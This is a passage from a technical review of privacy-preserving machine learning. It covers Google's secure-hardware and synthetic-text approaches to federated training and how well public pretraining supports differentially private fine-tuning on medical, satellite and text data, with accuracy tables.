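In simulations, banded noise was slightly better than BLT at strict privacy budgets. But banded noise works best when the engineers know the minimum gap between participations before training. With a timer they can only guess the gap, and BLT loses less from a wrong guess. In Spain they planned for a gap of 400 rounds and got about 300, and in Brazil they planned for 1,000 and got more than 2,000.

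### Training inside secure hardware

In 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system that moves training off the phone. It relies on trusted execution environments, processor features that hide a running program's memory from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Google had already used similar hardware for statistics and summaries (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*).

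1. A key service, itself running in secure hardware, offers the phone an encryption key.
2. The phone checks a public log for the service's software and for the programs that will be allowed to use the data.
3. It encrypts its training text, ties it to that list of programs and uploads it.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to secure hardware running a listed program.
5. That program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only results with noise in them.

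The text now leaves the phone, so this is no longer federated learning by the usual definition. Google defines the term by participants' control over their data and over the programs that may use it. Outsiders can read the training program and check that it adds the promised noise, whereas with the older system they had to trust the server. They still have to trust the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure processors have known weaknesses.

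If a program crashed after releasing a result and then repeated the round with fresh noise, an observer could combine the two results and learn more about the private data than from either one alone. The system therefore doesn't let a program restart from a point before its last release.

Because phones only have to prepare an upload, far more of them can contribute. For the Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. In a live test of an English model, with 3.5 million phones in each group, typing speed and corrections did not clearly differ from those with the production model. After conversion to δ = 10⁻⁶, ε fell from about 5.6 to 3.0, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

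The operator can still see which encrypted uploads enter each round, so the privacy accounting doesn't yet include any gain from random sampling. Hiding which uploads are chosen would lower ε without adding noise. Secure hardware could also remove the limit that phones place on model size, but so far Google has used it only for models of up to 10 million weights. Much larger models may need graphics processors inside the secure environment and faster connections between machines.

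### Training on private synthetic text

Another way around the phone's limits is to use private data only to choose synthetic text, then train a model on that text at the server, as *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) proposed.

1. The server starts with a set of public text samples. It makes several variations of each one and averages their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
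2. It sends up to 2,048 of these averages to every client.
3. For each private text, the client finds the closest sample and gives it one vote. It adds noise to its vote counts, and secure aggregation reveals only the total.
4. The server subtracts a threshold from each total to remove counts that are mostly noise. It then draws samples at random, favoring those with more votes.
5. A language model hides random words in the chosen samples and fills them in again, which produces new candidates for the next vote.
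6. After 11 rounds, the server shows LLaMA-2-7B, a larger language model, three of the chosen samples at a time and asks for a similar text. It repeats this until it has 2 million texts.

Only the votes use private data, so the server can train any number of models on the finished text without further privacy loss. Developers can also read the text when something goes wrong, which they can't do with data on phones.

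Hou and colleagues tested the method with 1,250 simulated clients and user-level guarantees of ε = 1.29 and 7.58. They trained DistilGPT2, which has 82 million weights, and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. The results at ε = 1.29 are below, with those for models that used no private data or had no privacy protection.

| Training | Jobs | Forums | Microblogs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
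| Public text only | 69.5% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Public text expanded by LLaMA-2 | 70.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 63.3% |
| On-device, federated averaging | 70.1% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 63.6% |
| On-device, DP-FTRL | 70.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| PrE-Text | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Private text expanded by LLaMA-2, no privacy | 73.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 68.0% |

PrE-Text beat on-device training on all four datasets. Loosening the budget to ε = 7.58 raised its accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

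PrE-Text also required much less of the clients than on-device training did. On-device training sent all 82 million weights in each direction for 100 rounds. PrE-Text sent each client about 800,000 numbers per round and received 2,048 back. Including a one-time download of the embedding model, a client downloaded roughly 440 times less in total. Processing one text took half a second instead of three seconds. Training only LoRA matrices on the device would have narrowed the difference in uploads, but Hou and colleagues didn't test this.

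Some of PrE-Text's advantage came from LLaMA-2 rather than the votes. Expanding public text with LLaMA-2, without any private data, did about as well as on-device training on three of the four datasets. The on-device models started from the ordinary public text, so a fairer test would start them from the expanded text too. With the expanded public text as the baseline, PrE-Text kept 36% to 57% of the non-private gain.

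The small number of clients also put on-device training at a disadvantage. With 82 million trained weights, 100 rounds and all 1,250 clients in every round, the independent noise vector needed for ε = 1.29 would be more than 200 times as long as the largest possible average update. PrE-Text adds noise to only 2,048 vote counts, so the noise interferes much less.

In a second experiment, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B itself on 50,000 synthetic texts. At ε = 1.29, accuracy on job advertisements rose from 45.8% to 52.2%, close to the 52.6% reached without privacy. On microblogs it rose only from 47.3% to 48.4%. These results show that a federation can adapt a model too large for any client to run. However, the texts treated as private came from C4, and LLaMA-2 may have seen some of them in pretraining, which would make them easier to imitate.

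### Newer methods, and when direct training still wins

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (2025) introduced a successor called POPri and a benchmark designed to avoid text that models have already seen. POPri ranks samples by the clients' votes and uses the ranking to fine-tune the text generator. It closed up to 68% of the gap between fully private and non-private accuracy, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-text methods and 10% for private federated training.

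Google Research has criticized PrE-Text for relying on handwritten prompts and making poor use of private information during selection. Google's method, CTCL, generates private synthetic text with a model of only 140 million weights. Daly and colleagues have begun to explore generating synthetic data inside secure hardware.

Gboard now combines the two approaches by using a small model trained privately on phones to help weight the synthetic examples that a larger proofreading model is trained on. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes the weighting, which also uses a few results from live tests.

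Google still trains the small models directly on users' data. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, call this step "still critical" for launching them. Wu and colleagues got lower accuracy without it. They used a privately trained keyboard model to pick the most realistic synthetic text, and a new model trained only on that text reached 15.1% accuracy on US users' typing, compared with more than 17% for private training on phones. Their selection method was simpler than PrE-Text or POPri, so newer methods might narrow the gap.

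Direct training also benefits more from a very large population. With a million clients instead of 1,250, the noise in the DistilGPT2 experiment could fall from more than 200 times the largest possible average update to about 0.3 times that size. A company with that many users and a model small enough for their phones has good reason to train on the phones. Synthetic text is more promising for a company with a few thousand users or a model that phones can't run.

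## What happens when the private data differ from the pretraining data?

Private fine-tuning has worked best on data that resemble the pretraining data. CIFAR-10 is the clearest example, because ImageNet includes all ten of its classes. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) argues that a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize objects such as cats and airplanes, so private training on CIFAR-10 mostly teaches it to recognize them at low resolution.

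CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million web images, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on CIFAR-10, so this result has ε = 0. Models trained on CIFAR-10 without privacy reach about 99%, which leaves less than three points for private training to gain.

Such a small range also makes it hard to tell good private methods from mediocre ones. In *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search*, Cattan, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022) trained only the first and last layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network instead of all layers. At ε = 1, this raised accuracy from 70.3% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100, but only from 94.7% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10.

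The same doubt applies to more impressive results. Private training on ImageNet from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. Some of these experiments used JFT, Google's proprietary image collection, as the public data for pretraining, even though outsiders could not download it and could download ImageNet, which stood in for the private data.

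Tramèr and colleagues expect that the data most in need of protection, such as medical records, are often poorly represented on the web. They cite BASIC-L, a large image-and-text model that scored 59.6% on PCam without fine-tuning. In PCam, a model must decide whether a piece of lymph node tissue contains a tumor, so guessing scores 50%.

They also object to treating everything on the web as public. GPT-2 can complete a man's phone number because he once included it in a document that ended up online. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertise the result as private, but the model could still output his number because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Google's keyboard models have the same limitation, since their guarantee protects what users typed but not the people mentioned in the web pages used for pretraining.

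Their last concern is that pretraining helps most with models too large for people's devices. Users might then have to send their data to a company's servers to benefit from a privately trained model.

### Can public features help with unfamiliar images?

An early reply, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), included private fine-tuning on two collections of chest X-rays. Tramèr and colleagues accept that its accuracy was close to the best non-private results, but point out that it included no private training from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed.

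Thaker, Setlur and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, using PCam and two sets of satellite images, fMoW and RESISC45. They used a CLIP model whose pretraining data were only about 0.03% satellite and aerial images. These are the accuracies without privacy.

| Training | PCam | fMoW | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 51.2% | 1.6% | 56.3% |
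| From scratch | 78.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| All weights, pretrained | 82.5% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Head, pretrained | 83.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |

With privacy budgets from ε = 0.3 to 5, pretrained models beat models trained privately from scratch on all three datasets. The largest gain was 67 points, but the gain on PCam was at most about 4 points. Training only the head worked better than training all the weights, and the difference on RESISC45 was more than 50 points.

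Untuned accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether pretraining will help. CLIP may be unable to match a tissue image to the word "tumor" and still produce features that separate tumors from healthy tissue, and a new head can learn that separation from the private data. However, training only the head limits accuracy, even though it works best under noise. On fMoW, it reached 42.1% without privacy, 16 points below full fine-tuning.

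Thaker and colleagues explain their results with a simplified linear model. Suppose the pretrained network describes each image with 512 numbers, but all the tasks of interest depend on only 20 combinations of those numbers. Pretraining on public data can find those combinations, so private training has to learn only 20 weights instead of 512. The private task can have completely different labels, as long as it depends on the same combinations.

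*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) proposes another reason that pretraining helps private training more than it helps ordinary training. It hypothesizes that training has two phases, and that the first must find a good region among the possible settings of the weights. If pretraining on public data can bring the model to that region, the public data don't have to match the private data exactly.

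Pretraining can still do harm if the mismatch is large enough. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyzes small networks fine-tuned on private data whose features are rotated away from those in the pretraining data. The loss after private fine-tuning grows with the angle of rotation, and pretraining can be worse than starting from scratch. Jin and colleagues saw a similar outcome in their experiment on colorectal tissue when they trained all the weights, but not when they trained only the head.

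### Chest X-rays and closer pretraining data

Features learned from public data help with private images that differ from the pretraining images, but features learned from the same domain as the private images help much more. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained the same network from five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. Two of the starting points were pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, a separate X-ray collection, one normally and the other with differential privacy.

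The score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random X-ray showing a disease above a random one without it. Guessing scores 50. The last column gives the private model's gain over guessing as a share of the non-private model's gain.

| Starting point | Without privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 | 49% |
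| DINOv3, web images without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 | 65% |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 84.4 | 77.2 | 79% |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 87% |

Pretraining on X-rays instead of ImageNet raised scores by 2.6 points without privacy and by 15.3 points at the strictest privacy budget. The advantage was largest on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. There, the ImageNet model fell from 88.5 to 59.4, while the X-ray model fell from 94.3 to 90.5.

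The amount of pretraining data mattered less than its subject. DINOv3 did worse than the model pretrained on 153,255 X-rays, even though it was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, roughly 11,000 times as many.

The original objection partly applies to the X-ray model's strong score, because pretraining had already taught the model to find disease in chest X-rays and it may have needed little from the private data. A hospital considering this approach should first test the pretrained classifier on its own images, because private fine-tuning is only useful if it improves on the pretrained classifier's score.

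Private pretraining also protects each X-ray used for pretraining, which addresses the concern that "public" data can be sensitive. It lowered performance by about five points at ε ≤ 1, but the resulting model still beat the ImageNet and DINOv3 models.

In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), including Tramèr and Kamath, propose standard tests that address the objection. They recommend two medical datasets, CheXpert for chest X-rays and EyePACS for eye disease, and fixed privacy budgets of ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8. Their public leaderboard records which pretraining data each result used. They also suggest tracking the best untuned models (ε = 0), so that nobody presents a private result as the best when one of these models has already beaten it.

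### Measuring transfer difficulty

Tobaben and colleagues measured how far a task is from the pretraining data by comparing two ways of fine-tuning without privacy. If A is the accuracy from training all the weights and H the accuracy from training only the head, the transfer difficulty is

100 · (A − H) / A.

A low value means the pretrained features already suit the task. SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, has a high value. With 1,000 training images, full fine-tuning reached 91.6% accuracy and training only the head reached 43.1%, so the difficulty is 52.9.

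The table shows the accuracy of a ViT-B network, pretrained on ImageNet, on three datasets with 100 images per class. Each figure is for the best choice of trained weights.

| Dataset | Transfer difficulty | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 90.6% | 93.9% | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 71.6% | 82.4% | 88.1% | 91.6% |
| SVHN | 52.9 | 17.0% | 23.5% | 53.4% | 91.2% |

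CIFAR-10 and SVHN can be compared fairly because each has ten classes and 1,000 training images. At ε = 1, privacy lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 74 on SVHN. Even at ε = 2, accuracy on SVHN was only 23.5%, hardly better than the roughly 20% from always answering "1", the most common digit in the test images.

Transfer difficulty can be low even for medical images. It is only 3.8 for PCam, a medical image dataset, although untuned CLIP does no better than guessing on it. Training only the head on 1,000 images gave 79.8% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 87.1% for the best non-private model.

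Low difficulty isn't enough for good accuracy with privacy, though. Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, has a difficulty of 0.2. With about ten images per class, its best accuracy was 99.5% without privacy and 16.0% at ε = 1. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has a higher difficulty of 1.7 but only ten classes, so 1,000 images gave it about 100 per class. Its accuracy at ε = 1 was 81.3%.

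The measure can also be misleading. Retinopathy, a task based on EyePACS, has a difficulty of 0.2 because neither method learned much. With a ResNet-50, full private fine-tuning scored 73.6% at every budget from ε = 1 to 8, the same score a model would get by always giving the most common diagnosis.

### How much more data does privacy require?

Tobaben and colleagues estimated that, to match a non-private model, a private one needs 4 to 8 times as many images per class at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. At ε = 1, training only the head required the smallest increase, about 20 times, and training all the weights required the largest.

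The increase was about the same for easy and hard datasets, even though the accuracy loss was much larger on SVHN. This is because the target was the accuracy of a non-private model trained on only five or ten images per class. On SVHN, that target was just 15% to 42%, depending on the network and the weights trained.

For example, with FiLM and ten images per class, non-private ViT-B reached 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.0% on SVHN. Based on interpolation between the published accuracies, a private model at ε = 1 needs about 245 images per class to match that accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 315 on SVHN, or roughly 25 and 32 times as many. The increases are similar, but the SVHN model still misclassifies more than two thirds of images.

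The accuracy gap between private and non-private training at a fixed amount of data depends on how quickly accuracy improves as data are added. Increasing the training data from 5 to 100 images per class raised non-private FiLM accuracy from 92.1% to 98.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 22.1% to 87.7% on SVHN. A private model performs as if it had been trained on much less data, so it loses a few points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and most of the accuracy on SVHN.

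If a multiplier of 30 also held at higher accuracies, matching the non-private SVHN model trained on 100 images per class would take about 3,000 images per class at ε = 1. The experiments used at most 500, so this is untested. The SVHN average also includes a case where the non-private model had learned almost nothing, so the private model needed no extra data to match it.

### When is it worth adapting the features?

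FiLM's advantage over training only the head grows as transfer gets harder and as ε increases. The accuracies are for ViT-B with 1,000 training images, with the head's result first and FiLM's second. The dSprites task is to locate a simple drawn shape.

| Dataset | Transfer difficulty | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.4 | 20.8%, 11.7% | 79.9%, 78.7% | 93.3%, 94.1% |
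| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 7.0%, 7.1% | 49.9%, 52.9% | 77.6%, 83.8% |
| SVHN | 52.9 | 23.3%, 25.1% | 35.3%, 52.4% | 43.1%, 79.1% |
| dSprites, location | 71.4 | 6.9%, 8.0% | 9.4%, 29.8% | 19.1%, 68.1% |
| Average of 19 datasets | | 29.4%, 28.8% | 50.8%, 53.6% | 59.9%, 68.9% |

At ε = 1 with this little data, FiLM's flexibility helps little, even on tasks that need it. At ε = 8, it led by 17 points on SVHN and 20 on dSprites. A developer with a strict privacy budget and few images might as well train only the head, but should reconsider if more data become available and the pretrained features fit the task poorly.

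### Choosing pretraining text that resembles the private text

Language models can also learn from unfamiliar private text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, which has six billion weights, at ε = 8 and 16, both loose privacy budgets. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions more on text missing from its pretraining data than on text it had already seen. This shows that the model learned something, but the changed predictions could still be wrong.

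A developer who pretrains a small model can narrow the mismatch in advance, as Yu and colleagues did with the selective pretraining described earlier.

Selecting the text used little of the privacy budget. The classifier that picked out web text resembling the private emails had a budget of ε = 0.7. The team trained it on five web passages for each private one, which made each private passage less likely to be sampled and so reduced the privacy loss. To keep the total ε at 7.3, they only had to raise the fine-tuning noise multiplier from 1.00 to 1.03.

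The table gives next-word accuracy on the Enron emails after private fine-tuning. Both columns used the same amount of pretraining text.

| Weights in the model | Random web text | Selected web text |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| 45 million | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| 82 million | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| 124 million | 37.2% | 38.4% |
| 355 million | 38.4% | 39.4% |

Selection added only about one point, but that was enough for the 124-million-weight model with selected text to match the 355-million-weight model with random text. All these models also beat an untuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, so the private emails provided a gain that model size alone did not.

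For a small model, the choice of text can matter more than the amount. The 21-million-weight model did no better with the whole web collection than with a random 15% of it. This finding is useful for phones, which can run only small models.

Yu and colleagues also tested selection on two GLUE tasks at ε = 4. Compared with pretraining on the full public collection, selection raised the accuracy of a model with 5 million weights, not counting word embeddings, by 4.6 points on SST-2 and 1.4 on MNLI. A 25-million-weight model pretrained on selected text matched or beat 44-million-weight models pretrained without selection.

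SST-2 may have gained more than MNLI because it was less similar to the pretraining text to begin with. In a rough test of overlap, 44 of the 100 most common nouns in MNLI were also among the 100 most common in the pretraining text, compared with 25 for SST-2's film reviews. Selection raised these counts to 51 and 40. Counting nouns can't show whether the pretraining text contains actual test sentences.

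Selection helped less when training was not private, and the same was true of closer pretraining for the X-rays. The noise added for privacy makes it harder for the model to learn from private data, so the model benefits more from learning the same things beforehand.

### Would these results hold in a federation?

The results on X-rays, satellite images, few-shot learning and selective pretraining all come from central training, with guarantees for single images or passages of text. The data multipliers are especially hard to transfer, because under user-level DP, collecting 30 times as many photos from the same people doesn't reduce the effect of the noise. That takes more people, probably many more, but the central experiments can't show how many.

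Central training is also easier to tune, whereas federated runs took so much compute that Tobaben and colleagues did only a small search. Federated training must also handle uneven data.

Resemblance to the pretraining data may also matter less than the number of users, as the smaller losses on handwriting than on CIFAR-100 suggested.

Some recent federated medical experiments use very loose privacy budgets, so they are less informative than experiments with meaningful budgets would be. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) trained networks on brain scans at several institutions, each of which added its own noise. With a fixed noise level, it tested ε from 100 to 2,000, and one institution's training loss kept rising at the smaller values. At ε = 100, the factor e^ε has 44 digits, which means almost no formal protection, yet the model still failed to learn.

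Earlier results were more encouraging. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes a federated study of tissue slides in which private training lost some accuracy but stayed competitive at moderate privacy budgets.

Hospitals may also be able to avoid privately fine-tuning a large network. In *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* (2025), each hospital runs its images through DINOv2, a frozen public network, and trains a small generative model on the resulting features with differential privacy. The hospitals can then share artificial features instead of patients' images. This method still depends on DINOv2's features capturing what matters in a scan, since it doesn't adapt them.

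For text, the evidence is indirect. FedMentor reports results on mental-health conversations but gives no total ε. Granqvist and colleagues found a modest rise in perplexity on the multilingual Aya data, but this is an average over many languages and could hide a much larger rise for languages that were rare in the pretraining text.
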